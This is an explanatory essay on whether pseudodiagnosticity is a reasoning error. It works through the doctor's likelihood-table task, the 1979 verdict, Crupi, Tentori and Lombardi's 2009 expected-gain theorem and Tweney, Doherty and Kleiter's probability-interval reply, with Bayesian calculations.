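# Is pseudodiagnosticity an error? The dispute between Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi and Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter

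## What is the pseudodiagnosticity task, and why was the usual choice called an error?

Psychologists use the term pseudodiagnosticity for a tendency to collect evidence that seems to help decide between two hypotheses but, on their analysis, does not. In the task they use to study it, a participant has to choose between two hypotheses, knows how often a certain finding occurs when the first hypothesis is true, and may look up one more figure. Most people ask how often a second finding occurs under that same hypothesis, while fewer ask how often the first finding occurs under the other one. In 1979 Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo judged the usual choice to be an error, and that was the standard view until Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi challenged it in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* (2009).

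### The task and its table

Suppose a patient has exactly one of two diseases, H or not-H. The diseases are equally common, so each has a prior probability (its probability before the doctor considers any symptoms) of .50. The doctor has observed that the patient has two symptoms, D1 and D2, but does not know how often each disease produces each symptom.

Four likelihoods would supply that knowledge. A likelihood is the probability of a finding if a given hypothesis is true. The doctor has one of the four, that 70% of people with disease H have symptom D1. This is written P(D1|H) = .70, where the bar means "given".

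| | Disease H | Disease not-H |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom D1 | Anchor value: .70 | Row value: hidden |
| Symptom D2 | Column value: hidden | Diagonal value: hidden |

The three hidden cells are named for their position relative to the anchor. The row value, P(D1|not-H), is the frequency of the same symptom under the other disease. The column value, P(D2|H), is the frequency of the second symptom under the same disease. The diagonal value, P(D2|not-H), is the frequency of the second symptom under the other disease. The doctor may uncover one of the three and must then name the disease.

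Experimenters usually tried to stop participants from guessing at the hidden cells by using invented or unnamed diseases and by pairing symptoms with no obvious connection, such as cough and leg pain. Such pairings also make it reasonable to assume conditional independence, meaning that once the doctor knows which disease the patient has, the presence of one symptom gives no further information about the other.

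### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem is the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of a finding. It is easiest to use here in terms of odds, that is, the probability of H divided by the probability of not-H:

P(H|D1) / P(not-H|D1) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(D1|H) / P(D1|not-H)

The left side gives the posterior odds, the odds after the doctor has taken the symptom into account. The first fraction on the right gives the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, the likelihood of the symptom under H divided by its likelihood under not-H. A ratio above 1 favours H, and a ratio below 1 favours not-H. If the ratio is exactly 1, the symptom does not help to tell the two diseases apart, however common it is.

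If the doctor uncovers the row value and it is .50, the likelihood ratio is .70 / .50 = 1.4. The prior odds were 1, so the posterior odds are also 1.4, and the probability of H is 1.4 / 2.4, or .583. This is a modest rise from .50, even though 70% of people with H have the symptom. If the row value is .10 instead, the ratio is 7 and the probability of H is .875. If it is .90, the ratio is about .78 and the probability of H falls to about .44. A symptom can therefore be evidence against a disease even though most people with that disease have it. Conversely, a symptom that only 10% of H patients have is strong evidence for H if just 1% of the others have it.

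This all concerns only D1. A doctor who knew all four figures could also calculate the ratio for D2 and, if D1 and D2 are conditionally independent, multiply the two ratios.

### The experiments

In the original 1979 experiment, participants imagined that they were undersea explorers who had found a pot and had to decide which of two islands it came from. They knew two of the pot's features. All four likelihoods were hidden, so there was no anchor, and participants could uncover any two. Of the six possible pairs, only the two that give the likelihood of the same feature for both islands yield a likelihood ratio. According to Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, the overwhelming majority chose some other pair and then drew a conclusion from it.

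The 1981 study used a booklet modelled on the earlier one, and its numbers show how the choice could mislead. The explorer telephoned museums on Coral Island and Shell Island, and each call bought one percentage. For the first pot, a participant who called Coral twice would learn that 61% of Coral's pots had a wide mouth, like the one in hand, and that 52% had curved handles, again like the one in hand. That sounds like a case for Coral. But the figures for Shell were 66% and 58%, so each feature favoured Shell. (The margin was thin: if the features are conditionally independent, the two together put the probability of Shell at about .55.)

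In that study participants worked through four pots and learned after each whether they had named the right island. In the control group, 20% chose a row for the first pot and 33% for the fourth. Picking two cells at random would produce a row a third of the time, so the group began below chance and ended at it. Luck helped to keep the habit going, since all 41 control participants who chose a non-row pair for the third pot and still named the right island chose a non-row pair again. A second group had to uncover a third cell each time, which always completed a row. In that group, the share choosing a row with their first two cells rose from 26% to 71%. Doherty and colleagues stress that every control participant who uncovered a non-row pair for the last pot still named an island. This is weaker evidence of misplaced confidence than it looks, because the booklet did not offer "can't tell"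 as an answer until after the fourth pot.

In 1982 Kern and Doherty gave the task to 65 senior medical students who had finished the academic part of their degree and were working in clinics. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996) describe the procedure in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*. The students read about a patient on an island where two fictitious diseases, Type A and Type B, were about equally common. The patient had a high fever and a rash. Below this was the two-by-two table. One cell showed that the probability of a rash given Type A was .84, and opaque stickers covered the other three. Each student peeled off one sticker and wrote down a diagnosis.

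Kern and Doherty reported that 83% of the students did not choose the symptom information that Bayes' theorem requires. Each of the 65 students did two such problems, and only 11 (17%) chose that information on both. The 83% evidently includes students who chose it on one problem but not the other, so the share of individual choices that were wrong may have been lower.

The students started with one figure and could add only one. In the 1979 design, participants had started with none and put together a pair. Feeney, Evans and Clibbens (1997) drew attention to this change in *Probabilities, Utilities and Hypothesis Testing*. The later format became the usual one, and the doctor's problem above uses it.

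Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan used the task in 1993 with a story about a car. Your sister owns either an X or a Y, and you can't remember which. You remember that it does over 25 miles per gallon and has had no major mechanical problems in the two years she has owned it. You learn that 65% of car Xs do over 25 miles per gallon. You may now find out one of three things: the percentage of car Ys that do over 25 miles per gallon (the row value), the percentage of car Xs without major mechanical problems (the column value), or the percentage of car Ys without them (the diagonal value). The column value was chosen by 59% of participants. Tsiourpas, Vallée-Tourangeau and Kordoutis (2010) report in *Determinants of diagnostic and pseudodiagnostic information selection* that 74% did not choose the row value, which leaves 26% who did and about 15% who chose the diagonal value.

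The same researchers then ran a version in which only 35% of car Xs did over 25 miles per gallon. This time most participants did not choose the column value. So the preference for staying with the same hypothesis depends on the anchor being fairly high.

The researchers worried that participants might assume the two percentages for a finding have to add up to 100. If 65% of car Xs do over 25 miles per gallon, the figure for car Ys would have to be 35%, and there would be no point in asking for it. In their 1996 paper, Doherty and colleagues gave 155 students prominent instructions that the figures could add up to anything. More students chose the row value than in most earlier studies, and the researchers accepted that the mistaken assumption may have contributed to earlier results, but the tendency to choose other values remained.

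### The charge of error

The argument that these choices are mistaken is short, and can be set out in terms of the doctor's problem:

1. To choose well between H and not-H, the doctor should revise the prior probabilities by Bayes' theorem.
2. That revision needs a likelihood ratio, and so needs the likelihoods of one and the same finding under both hypotheses.
3. The doctor has P(D1|H) and may uncover one more value. Only the row value, P(D1|not-H), completes a ratio.
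4. The doctor has no basis for filling in the other cells by estimation.
5. The column and diagonal values are therefore worthless, and the row value is the only rational choice.

The second step comes from the 1979 paper, which stated that revised probabilities "can be calculated only if" both likelihoods of a piece of data are available. The fourth appears in the 1993 paper, where Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan wrote that there were "no valid grounds" for making reasonable estimates in advance.

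Suppose the doctor uncovers the column value and finds .80. Both symptoms are now known to be common in people with H, but the doctor doesn't know how common either is in people with not-H, and so can't calculate a likelihood ratio for either symptom. If each symptom occurs in 90% of people with not-H, the probability of H given both symptoms is about .41. If each occurs in 20% of them, it is about .93. On the original view, a doctor who diagnoses H at this point is treating a high likelihood as if it were a high likelihood ratio.

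The argument does not depend on the size of the anchor. Whether it is .84, .65 or .35, the row value is the right choice. Nor does it matter what the doctor hopes to find, since each of the three hidden values takes one choice to reveal. This is why the verdict was so harsh. According to the 1979 paper, participants "actively chose irrelevant information and ignored relevant information" that they could have had just as easily. Psychologists often excuse mental shortcuts because most work well in some settings, though badly in others. Doherty and colleagues recalled in 1981 that they had made no such allowance for pseudodiagnosticity, which they had argued was "wholly dysfunctional and irrational".

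### One hypothesis at a time

The 1979 paper speculated that medical students get this wrong because it is far easier to think about two findings in relation to one hypothesis than about one finding in relation to two. In 1993 Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan made the stronger claim that "people can only think of one hypothesis at a time". They proposed that working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, has room for only one of the alternatives, and that people prefer to test the one they believe to be true. On this account, an anchor of .65 makes car X seem the likely answer, so people ask for more information about car X.

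The account also explains the choices people make with the low anchor. If only 35% of car Xs do over 25 miles per gallon, car X looks doubtful, so people ask about car Y instead. Some of them ask for the row value, which is the missing half of the likelihood ratio. On this explanation, they are still thinking about only one car and need not understand likelihood ratios any better than the participants who saw 65%.

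Mynatt and colleagues also tested a prediction about decisions to act, by rewriting the story so that the participant was thinking of buying a car and cared about fuel consumption and reliability. Now 51% chose the row value, about twice the earlier share. They attributed this to buyers wanting good mileage for its own sake and so comparing the two cars on it. Girotto, Evans and Legrenzi objected in 1996 that the stories' opening lines also differed, with one emphasising a particular car and the other a pair of qualities. When they swapped the emphasis, the result reversed, with more row choices in the story about the sister's car. Tsiourpas and colleagues later found an advantage for buying decisions again, in a version where participants picked two figures out of four. The evidence from buying decisions depends too much on wording to give the working-memory account much support.

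A task that presents the likelihoods in pairs gives a better clue to the source of the difficulty. In 1986 Skov and Sherman asked people to find out whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo, two species on an imaginary planet. Participants could see what proportion of each species had each feature, and they chose which features to ask about. They strongly preferred features that separated the species well, such as one found in 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos, over features with nearly equal rates. Doherty and colleagues concluded in 1996 that people can at least partly appreciate a difference between likelihoods when they are shown both. But people fail to look for the second likelihood when they are shown only one. To choose the row value, a participant has to realise that the unseen figure might be as large as the one shown, or larger.

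Researchers soon connected this with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The 1981 paper suggested a link to an experiment Peter Wason published in 1960, in which participants had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 by proposing sequences of their own. Someone who suspects "numbers increasing by two" might propose 8-10-12, be told that it fits the rule, and feel confirmed, without noticing that it fits "increasing numbers" equally well. The doctor who looks up a second symptom of disease H is in a similar position, because a symptom that fits H may fit not-H just as well.

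Crupi and colleagues recount how the finding became influential well beyond the laboratory. In 1983 Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom described neglect of the alternative hypothesis as a "powerful metabias" in human reasoning. In 1990 the philosopher Stephen Stich used pseudodiagnosticity as a leading example against the claim that evolution or philosophical argument rules out irrationality. By 1999 a medical author had listed it among the major classes of error in inexperienced physicians' decisions.

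## How did Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi argue that the usual choice is the best one?

Crupi and colleagues argue that psychologists misapplied Bayes' theorem. In their view, the psychologists should have asked which hidden value would most help the doctor name the right disease, instead of asking which one completes a likelihood ratio. They accept the theorem itself and the experimenters' description of the task, and they don't suggest that participants misread the question. Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, later called this kind of objection "norm misapplication", to distinguish it from disputes about which theory of rationality to use or how participants understood the wording.

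In 1997 Feeney and colleagues argued that giving participants one figure at the start changes which choice is best, so Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi were not quite right to believe in 2009 that nobody had yet challenged the row-only verdict in print. But Feeney and colleagues worked this out only for a simplified task with yes-or-no answers, and their argument relied on what people already know about things like cars. The 2009 argument covers the ordinary task, in which the diseases are invented and participants have no such knowledge.

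### The truth seeker

Crupi and colleagues begin with the doctor's goal. They define a truth seeker as someone who values a correct choice of hypothesis at 1 and a wrong one at 0, whichever hypothesis is true. For a truth-seeking doctor, the expected value of naming a disease is the probability that the patient has it, so the doctor names the more probable disease.

Looking up a value is worthwhile if it raises the doctor's chance of being right. For each figure that the hidden cell might contain, one can work out how probable the leading disease would then be. The expected gain is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how probable each figure is, minus the doctor's chance of being right without looking. If no possible figure would change the diagnosis, the expected gain is zero, however much the figure might change the doctor's confidence.

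The instructions support this description of what participants were trying to do. They asked participants to choose between two hypotheses and gave no hint that one mistake would be worse than the other. Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan had themselves counted this as a merit of the task in 1993, because it kept motivation out of the results. A real doctor who might miss a fatal disease would need different values.

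### Four assumptions

To calculate the gains, Crupi and colleagues need four assumptions about what the doctor believes before uncovering anything.

1. The priors are fixed. H and not-H are equally common whatever the table contains. Participants learn the base rates separately, and the fact that 70% of people with H have D1 says nothing about how many people have H.
2. The symptoms are conditionally independent, as Mynatt and colleagues had also assumed.
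3. The unknown likelihoods have uniform distributions. Before looking, the doctor treats every figure from 0 to 1 as equally probable for each hidden cell.
4. The cells are independent of one another. Learning that one figure is .70 doesn't change what the doctor expects in the other three.

They support the second assumption with a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Fever and rash may occur together in the population because one disease causes both. If so, the association should disappear among people who have that disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* describes this as the common cause "screening off" the correlation between its effects.

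The third assumption is the contentious one. Crupi and colleagues defend it with the principle of indifference, by which you should give several alternatives the same probability if you know of no reason to favour one of them. One step in the original charge was that participants had no grounds for estimating the hidden figures, but under this principle a doctor with no grounds should spread probability evenly from 0 to 1. The average of that spread is .50, so the doctor does have an expectation about each hidden cell, though a vague one.

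The principle has a well-known weakness: its answer can depend on which quantity is assumed to be uniformly distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every side length is equally probable, a cube has a one-half chance of having sides under six inches. If every face area is equally probable, the chance is only a quarter, and the example gives no reason to prefer either assumption. The doctor's problem is less vulnerable to this objection because the task presents everything as percentages, which makes it natural to treat every percentage as equally probable. This supports the uniform distribution but doesn't prove that it is correct. Some critics of the principle hold that someone who is completely ignorant should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one,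 which is close to the position Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter took in their reply.

### One figure is already evidence

Given the four assumptions, a doctor who knows only P(D1|H) = .70 can revise the priors and do better than tossing a coin, contrary to the original view.

The patient has both symptoms. If the disease is H, the probability of this is .70 for D1 times an expected .50 for D2, which makes .35. If the disease is not-H, it is an expected .50 for each symptom, which makes .25. As the priors are equal, the probability of H is

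.35 / (.35 + .25) = .583

The unknown figures for D2 cancel out, so for any anchor *a* the probability of H is *a* / (*a* + ½). The doctor would get the same answer after uncovering a row value of exactly .50. H is the better guess if the anchor is above .50, and not-H is better if it is below. A doctor who couldn't look anything up would name H here and be right 58.3% of the time.

### What each of the three values is worth

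Since the doctor starts out inclined to name H, a hidden value is only useful if it might change that.

If the doctor uncovers the row value, *r*, the probability of H becomes .70 / (.70 + *r*), so the doctor switches to not-H if *r* is above .70. The diagonal value works in the same way, because if the disease is not-H, the probability of both symptoms is the row value times the diagonal value.

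If the doctor uncovers the column value, *c*, the probability of H becomes .70*c* / (.70*c* + .25). The doctor switches if *c* is below .25 / .70, or .357.

The gains depend on how often each switch would happen and how much good it would do:

- The chance of finding a column value below .357 is about 22%. (An even spread would make it 36%, but the patient has D2, which makes it less likely that D2 is rare under H.) In these cases not-H is true two-thirds of the time on average. By switching, the doctor goes from being right a third of the time to being right two-thirds of the time. The expected gain is about .074.
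- The chance of finding a row value above .70 is about 39%. But in these cases not-H is true only 55% of the time on average, so the doctor goes from being right 45% of the time to being right 55% of the time. The expected gain is .0375, and it is the same for the diagonal value.

So the row value would change the diagnosis more often, but it is worth only half as much. A doctor who looks up the column value will be right about 65.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a doctor who looks up the row value.

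The difference comes from the low column values. If only 10% of people with H have D2, the probability of not-H rises to .78, and if none of them do, the patient can't have H. No row value lowers the probability of H as much. A row value of .90 raises the probability of not-H to .56, and even a row value of 1 raises it only to .59, because the anchor of .70 is already fairly close to the maximum.

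A low row value can also raise the probability of H sharply, as the .10 did when it raised it to .875. But the doctor was going to name H anyway, so a truth seeker gains nothing from learning it. Much of the disagreement is about this point. The row value is useful for learning how strongly D1 supports H, but that adds nothing to the expected gain unless the diagnosis changes.

In general, let *p* be the probability of H after the doctor has taken account of the anchor but before looking anything up. For *p* between ½ and ⅔, the expected gains are

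column: (1 − *p*)² / 4*p*

row or diagonal: (2 − 3*p*)² / 4(1 − *p*)

Crupi and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every value of *p*. The column value has the highest expected gain when *p* is above ½, and the row and diagonal values tie for the highest when *p* is below ½. With equal priors, the column value is therefore best for anchors above .50, and the other two are best for anchors below it. At exactly .50, all three have an expected gain of .125.

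The pattern below .50 has the same explanation. An anchor of .35 makes not-H the leading hypothesis, and learning that one of the patient's symptoms is very rare under not-H would weaken that hypothesis most. Only the row and diagonal values could show this.

Two consequences contradict the original verdict. The row value is never the only rational choice, because the diagonal value is always equally good. The row value can also be worthless. For example, if H is twice as common as not-H and the anchor is .70, *p* is about .74, and H would still be the more probable disease even if everyone with not-H had D1.

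### Comparing the theorem with people's choices

Crupi and colleagues checked the theorem against the two 1993 experiments about the sister's car and against three clinical cases that Wolf, Gruppen and Billi gave in 1988 to doctors early in their residencies. Wolf and colleagues reported only how many doctors chose the row value.

| Experiment | Prior of H | Anchor | Column gain | Row or diagonal gain | Choices |
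|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mynatt and colleagues, high anchor | .50 | .65 | .084 | .053 | 59% column |
| Mynatt and colleagues, low anchor | .50 | .35 | .034 | .072 | 57% row or diagonal |
| Wolf and colleagues, Case 1 | .50 | .66 | .082 | .050 | 43% row |
| Wolf and colleagues, Case 2 | .50 | .58 | .099 | .082 | 58% row |
| Wolf and colleagues, Case 3 | .67 | .15 | .010 | .056 | 62% row |

In both of the 1993 experiments, most participants chose an option with the highest expected gain. Crupi and colleagues say that the usual pattern of responses "precisely matches" the rational analysis, but this is too strong for the experiment with the low anchor. In that experiment, 57% of participants chose the row or diagonal value, which is less than the 67% expected if they had picked at random from the three options. The change between the experiments is better evidence for the analysis, as the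 share of participants choosing the column value fell from 59% to 43% when the anchor dropped.

Case 2 fits the theorem badly, because most of the doctors chose the row value although the column value was better. Crupi and colleagues call the result anomalous and point out that the anchor was only slightly high. The mistake was also small, at about .017. In Case 1, 57% of the doctors avoided the row value, as they should have, but some of them may have chosen the equally poor diagonal value. Case 3 agrees with the theorem. Across the three cases, the row value became more popular as its gain improved relative to the column value's, which is encouraging for the 2009 analysis, though three cases are not many.

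These reports have gaps because of the old verdict that the row value is always right. If it is, the anchor doesn't matter and there is no reason to separate cases with different anchors. In 1985, Wolf and colleagues pooled the results from three such cases, and in 1991 they didn't report their anchors at all.

The theorem matters most for Kern and Doherty's medical students, whose anchor was .84. By the formulas above, the column value was worth about .056 to them and the row value about .010, so the students who failed to choose the "correct" sticker gave up almost nothing.

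### Good choices without good reasoning

Crupi and colleagues defend the choices that participants make, but say that these choices don't show that people seek information rationally in general. They also don't think that participants carry out anything like the calculation above. Participants would make the same choices if they simply asked about whichever hypothesis currently looked more probable. This habit is very close to Mynatt and colleagues' idea that people think about only one hypothesis at a time. Crupi and colleagues don't dispute that account of how people think, but they reject the claim that it leads them to choose badly.

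Thirty years of results therefore can't be used to decide between a rational and a non-rational account of the choices. Crupi and colleagues call this evidence "nondiagnostic".

Both accounts may be incomplete. Feeney, Evans and Venn (2000), in *A Rarity Heuristic for Hypothesis Testing*, report that in the experiment with the .65 anchor, about twice as many participants chose the row value as the diagonal value. A truth seeker has no reason to prefer either value, and both are about the same hypothesis. Perhaps a minority of participants do see the point of completing a likelihood ratio.

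Studies of other tasks also give mixed results. Crupi and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Baron, Beattie and Hershey, in which participants rated medical tests as moderately useful even when no result could have changed the treatment. A truth seeker would have rated those tests useless. Participants did, however, give higher ratings to tests that could change the decision. In Skov and Sherman's experiment with Gloms and Fizos, by contrast, people preferred features that separated the two species well, which was the way to maximise expected gain.

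### When people know something about the hidden figures

The theorem depends heavily on the doctor's ignorance, because the dividing line at .50 comes from the uniform distributions. If the doctor thought that most symptoms were uncommon, and expected hidden likelihoods to average .20 instead of .50, an anchor of .35 would count in favour of H, giving it a probability of about .64.

Feeney and colleagues had been studying how such expectations affect people's choices. In one of their problems, a friend has bought a house on one of two streets. The house has a garage and, depending on the version, a garden or a swimming pool. Participants learn what percentage of houses on the first street have the garden or pool. Participants know that gardens are common and pools are rare, so they can guess at the row value before they see it.

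In the first experiment of their 2000 paper, 187 students worked through this problem and three others like it. With an anchor of 80% and a common first feature, 63% of choices were for the column value and 28% for the row value. With the same anchor and a rare first feature, the shares were 44% and 43%. The researchers suspected a fixed habit of asking about rare features. In a second experiment, they changed the stories so that the rare feature was no longer surprising, for example by saying both cars were sports cars, but this made little difference.

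Crupi and colleagues decline to say whether these choices were right or wrong, because the house problems break three of the four assumptions:

- Uniformity fails because people have real expectations. When the same group asked participants in 2008 what row value they expected for common features, the averages for different problems ran from .49 up to .92.
- Conditional independence fails because houses with pools are more likely to have garages, whichever street they are on.
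- Independence between the cells fails because a street with many pools is probably a street with many garages. The anchor therefore gives a clue to the column value.

They argue that nobody can say which choice is best without a definite model of these dependencies, and that the mathematics would be daunting even for experts.

The next step is to relax only the uniformity assumption. Crupi and colleagues suggest a bell-like curve with an average of one-third as a model of what people expect for a mildly rare feature. If the row cell follows this curve, the anchor is .70 and everything else stays the same, the gain is about .038 from the column value and .002 from the row value. If the row cell follows the mirror-image curve, with an average of two-thirds, the gains are about .116 and .041. The column value is more useful in both cases, so the result for high anchors still holds. But rarity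 makes the row value less useful to a truth seeker. If 70% of the houses on one street have pools, that already points strongly to that street, and the other street is unlikely to have enough pools to reverse the conclusion. Participants, however, ask for the row value more often when the first feature is rare.

Feeney and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about rare features in their 1997 analysis. They valued any answer that left the participant nearly certain, including one that confirmed the leading hypothesis. Looking up a rare feature under the other hypothesis often gives such an answer. So whether people respond sensibly to rarity depends on whether greater certainty has any value when it doesn't change their choice.

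In the 2000 experiment, some students learned that just 10% of the first category had a common feature, such as a garden, yet 46% of their choices were for the column value. This result is hard to justify on either measure. With an anchor that low, the 2009 formulas give the column value an expected gain of zero, because even if every house on the first street had a garage, the second street would remain the better guess. Knowing that gardens are common only strengthens the case for the second street.

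## How did Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter defend the charge of error?

Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter replied in 2010. Tweney and Doherty had worked on the original 1979 paper. Kleiter studies probability logic, which deals with how certain a conclusion can be when its premises are only probable. Crupi had given them an advance copy of the 2009 paper and discussed it with them at length at a conference, but they were not persuaded. They concluded that the row value is the diagnostic choice. In their view, the column and diagonal values are worse than useless, because either one leaves the doctor more uncertain about H than before.

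### Limits instead of an average

Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter drop the 2009 assumption of uniform distributions. They let a hidden cell take any value and ask how low and how high the probability of H could then be. The range between these limits is a probability interval.

Kleiter (2018) gives the formulas in *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* and credits the first to the 2010 reply. The basic requirement is coherence, which means that your probabilities must not commit you to a set of bets you are bound to lose. Every value inside the interval meets this requirement, and the doctor knows nothing that favours one value over another.

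Take a doctor who has the anchor of .70 and is thinking only about D1. The one missing figure is the row value. The probability of H is lowest if the row value is 1:

lowest P(H|D1) = P(H) × P(D1|H) / (P(H) × P(D1|H) + P(not-H))

With equal priors this is .35 / (.35 + .50), or .412. At the other extreme, if nobody without H has D1, the patient must have H. So the probability of H is anywhere from .412 to 1. The 2009 answer of .583 is in this range.

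If the doctor looks up the row value and it is .50, the interval shrinks to a single point, .583. Any other row value would also give a single point, which is why Kleiter calls the row value the best choice.

Suppose the doctor instead looks up the column value and finds .60. The doctor can use this figure only by taking D2 into account, so the probability in question becomes P(H|D1,D2). If the symptoms are conditionally independent, 42% of people with H have both (.70 × .60). The doctor doesn't know what share of people with not-H have both, so the probability of H could be anywhere from .296, if all of them do (.21 / (.21 + .50)), to 1, if none do. This interval is wider than the one the doctor started with.

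The lower limit falls because two symptoms together can't be more common than one of them alone. The proportion of people with H who have the symptoms drops from .70 for one symptom to .42 for both, while the unknown proportion among people without H could still be as high as 1. Kleiter's formula doesn't need conditional independence. Without that assumption, anywhere from 30% to 60% of people with H could have both symptoms, which puts the lower limit between .231 and .375, still below the .412 for one symptom.

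The same reasoning gives a wider interval for the diagonal value. If the doctor learns P(D2|not-H) and takes both symptoms into account, she still doesn't know the column and row values. A column value close to 0 would make H almost impossible, and a row value of 0 would make it certain. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 1.

### Degradation

The interval keeps widening if the doctor continues to ask about the same disease. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter use "degradation" for cases like this, where adding premises widens the interval for the conclusion.

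Suppose the patient has several symptoms and the doctor learns that each occurs in 70% of people with H, but not how often each occurs in people without H. The highest possible probability of H is always 1. The table shows the lowest possible probability, with and without conditional independence, next to the probability that the 2009 method would give.

| Symptoms | Lowest, with conditional independence | Lowest, without it | Probability of H by the 2009 method |
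|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .412 | .412 | .583 |
| 2 | .329 | .286 | .662 |
| 3 | .255 | .091 | .733 |
| 4 | .194 | 0 | .793 |

Adding symptoms has opposite effects under the two methods. On the 2009 assumptions, each new figure of 70% further supports H, because the doctor expects an average of 50% under the other disease. On the interval method, each new symptom adds another unknown figure, so the doctor can rule out less. Without conditional independence, four symptoms are enough to leave the doctor with no information.

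Which column to believe depends on whether 50% is a fair expectation. If the symptoms are common in most illnesses, as tiredness and headache are, the rise to .793 is the kind of illusion that worried the original researchers. Kleiter compares the task to an experiment that needs a control group. If 70% of treated patients recover, you still need to know how many recover without treatment. This is a good argument for wanting the row value at some point, but a weaker one for looking it up first, because a doctor who asks about D1 in both diseases has no comparison for D2.

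Kleiter has also tried to show degradation without treating the known likelihoods as exact. Kleiter (2015), in *Modeling biased information seeking with second order probability distributions*, gives each probability a second-order distribution, which describes how sure you are about that probability. In an example from the 2018 paper, the prior is centred on .50, with about as much certainty as you would get from seeing ten patients, five of whom had H. Each likelihood under H is centred on two-thirds, as if 20 out of 30 people with H had the symptom. Each likelihood under not-H is uniform. A computer draws values from these distributions many times and works out the lowest and highest posterior each time. The two are the same with one symptom, but with three or four, the lowest values gather near 0 and the highest near 1.

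The widening in the example occurs because the computer has no information about how often the symptoms occur together within each disease, so it is weaker support for the 2010 reply than it seems. Each draw supplies a figure for every likelihood, including those under not-H, which are uniform just as they are in the 2009 analysis. If the computer assumed conditional independence, the lowest and highest posteriors would be the same for any number of symptoms.

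Lacking that information would also be a problem for a doctor who compared the diseases properly. Suppose four symptoms each occur in 70% of people with H and 50% of people with not-H, and the doctor knows all eight figures. If the symptoms are conditionally independent, the probability of H is .793. Without that assumption, the interval for the probability runs from 0 to 1. Wallmann and Kleiter prove more generally that, with enough symptoms, the interval can become completely uninformative even when the likelihoods under both hypotheses are known. The calculation with conditional independence is therefore a better argument against asking about only one disease than the simulated example, whose problem also arises when the doctor asks about both. It also fits the experiments, which used unrelated symptoms on purpose.

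### Has the doctor already seen the second symptom?

The comparison between .412 and .296 is problematic because .412 is a limit on P(H|D1) and .296 is a limit on P(H|D1,D2). These are probabilities given different evidence, so the column value hasn't made any one probability less certain.

Wallmann and Kleiter explain that a new premise can never widen the interval for the same conclusion, because whatever the old premises ruled out stays ruled out. Degradation appears only when the conclusion changes or one premise replaces another, and they list Bayes' theorem among the forms in which the conclusion changes. In the doctor's problem, learning the column value leaves the interval for P(H|D1) unchanged, at .412 to 1.

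So it matters which symptoms the doctor has observed before choosing. Kleiter's 2018 version of the problem gives the prior and the anchor but not which symptoms the patient has. But in the experiments, participants knew about both findings from the start, and Crupi and colleagues also describe both as already observed.

The table below shows the effect of this detail, calculated with the two methods already described. The calculation doesn't come from a published objection to the 2010 reply. It uses a row value of .50 and a column value of .60 for the intervals, assumes conditional independence, and gives the expected gains by the 2009 method.

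| Symptoms observed | Interval at the start | After row value | After column value | Row gain | Column gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 only | .412 to 1 | .583 | .412 to 1 | .0375 | 0 |
| D1 and D2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | .296 to 1 | .0375 | .074 |
| D1 at first, D2 only on choosing the column value | .412 to 1 | .583 | .296 to 1 | .0375 | .074 |

If the doctor has observed only D1, both methods favour the row value. The column and diagonal values are about a symptom the patient may not have, so they can't affect the diagnosis and their expected gain is zero. The original verdict would be correct in this case, including its claim that the row value is the only rational choice.

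If the doctor has observed both symptoms, as in the experiments, the interval method no longer supports the original verdict. With only the anchor known, P(H|D1,D2) could be anything from 0 to 1. The row value doesn't narrow this range, since D2 might be very rare in either disease. The column value now reduces the uncertainty, because it raises the lower limit to .296.

The widening that Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter describe happens only in the last case, where the doctor starts with D1 alone and choosing the column value also reveals that the patient has D2. Even then, the column value is worth about twice as much as the row value by the 2009 method. This is where the two methods really disagree, but it isn't the standard task.

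One could defend the 2010 comparison by saying that a doctor who looks up the row value may set D2 aside and report .583 as the probability of H given D1, making no claim about D2. Wallmann and Kleiter say it may often be rational to keep the number of premises small. But they also discuss the principle of total evidence, which requires you to use everything you know, and they warn that choosing the most precise interval leads to overconfidence. The doctor knows that the patient has D2, so using .583 as the probability that this patient has H amounts to assuming that D2 is equally common in both diseases. A doctor who could make that sort of assumption about D1 could have put the row value at .50 and arrived at .583 without looking anything up.

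The interval method and the 2009 method give the same answer for the standard task only when the anchor is high, so the interval method does not prove the 2009 theorem. When both symptoms have been observed, the column value gives a narrower interval than the row value whatever the anchor is. For example, an anchor of .35 and a column value of .60 give an interval of .174 to 1. Under the 2009 method, the row or diagonal value is the better choice when the anchor is that low.

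### Certainty and choosing correctly

The methods can disagree because a narrower interval doesn't always help the doctor choose. Suppose the doctor has observed both symptoms and learns that only 1% of people with H have D2. On the 2009 assumptions, the probability of H falls to about .03, and the doctor should name not-H. But the interval runs from .007 to 1. H could still be nearly certain, because the two symptoms might occur together even more rarely in people with not-H.

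Wallmann and Kleiter give an example in which a wider interval is more useful. A hypothesis has a prior of .10, and two findings are fairly common under it but almost universal under the alternative, which puts its posterior between .072 and .081. A third finding occurs in 40% of cases under the hypothesis and in only 0.1% under the alternative, and it moves the interval to between .917 and .982. The new interval is about seven times as wide, but anyone choosing between the two hypotheses should now change their mind. Wallmann and Kleiter conclude that the width of an interval has to be weighed against its position and the amount of evidence behind it. They write that "Probability logic is not decision theory," and their formal results don't provide a way to do this weighing.

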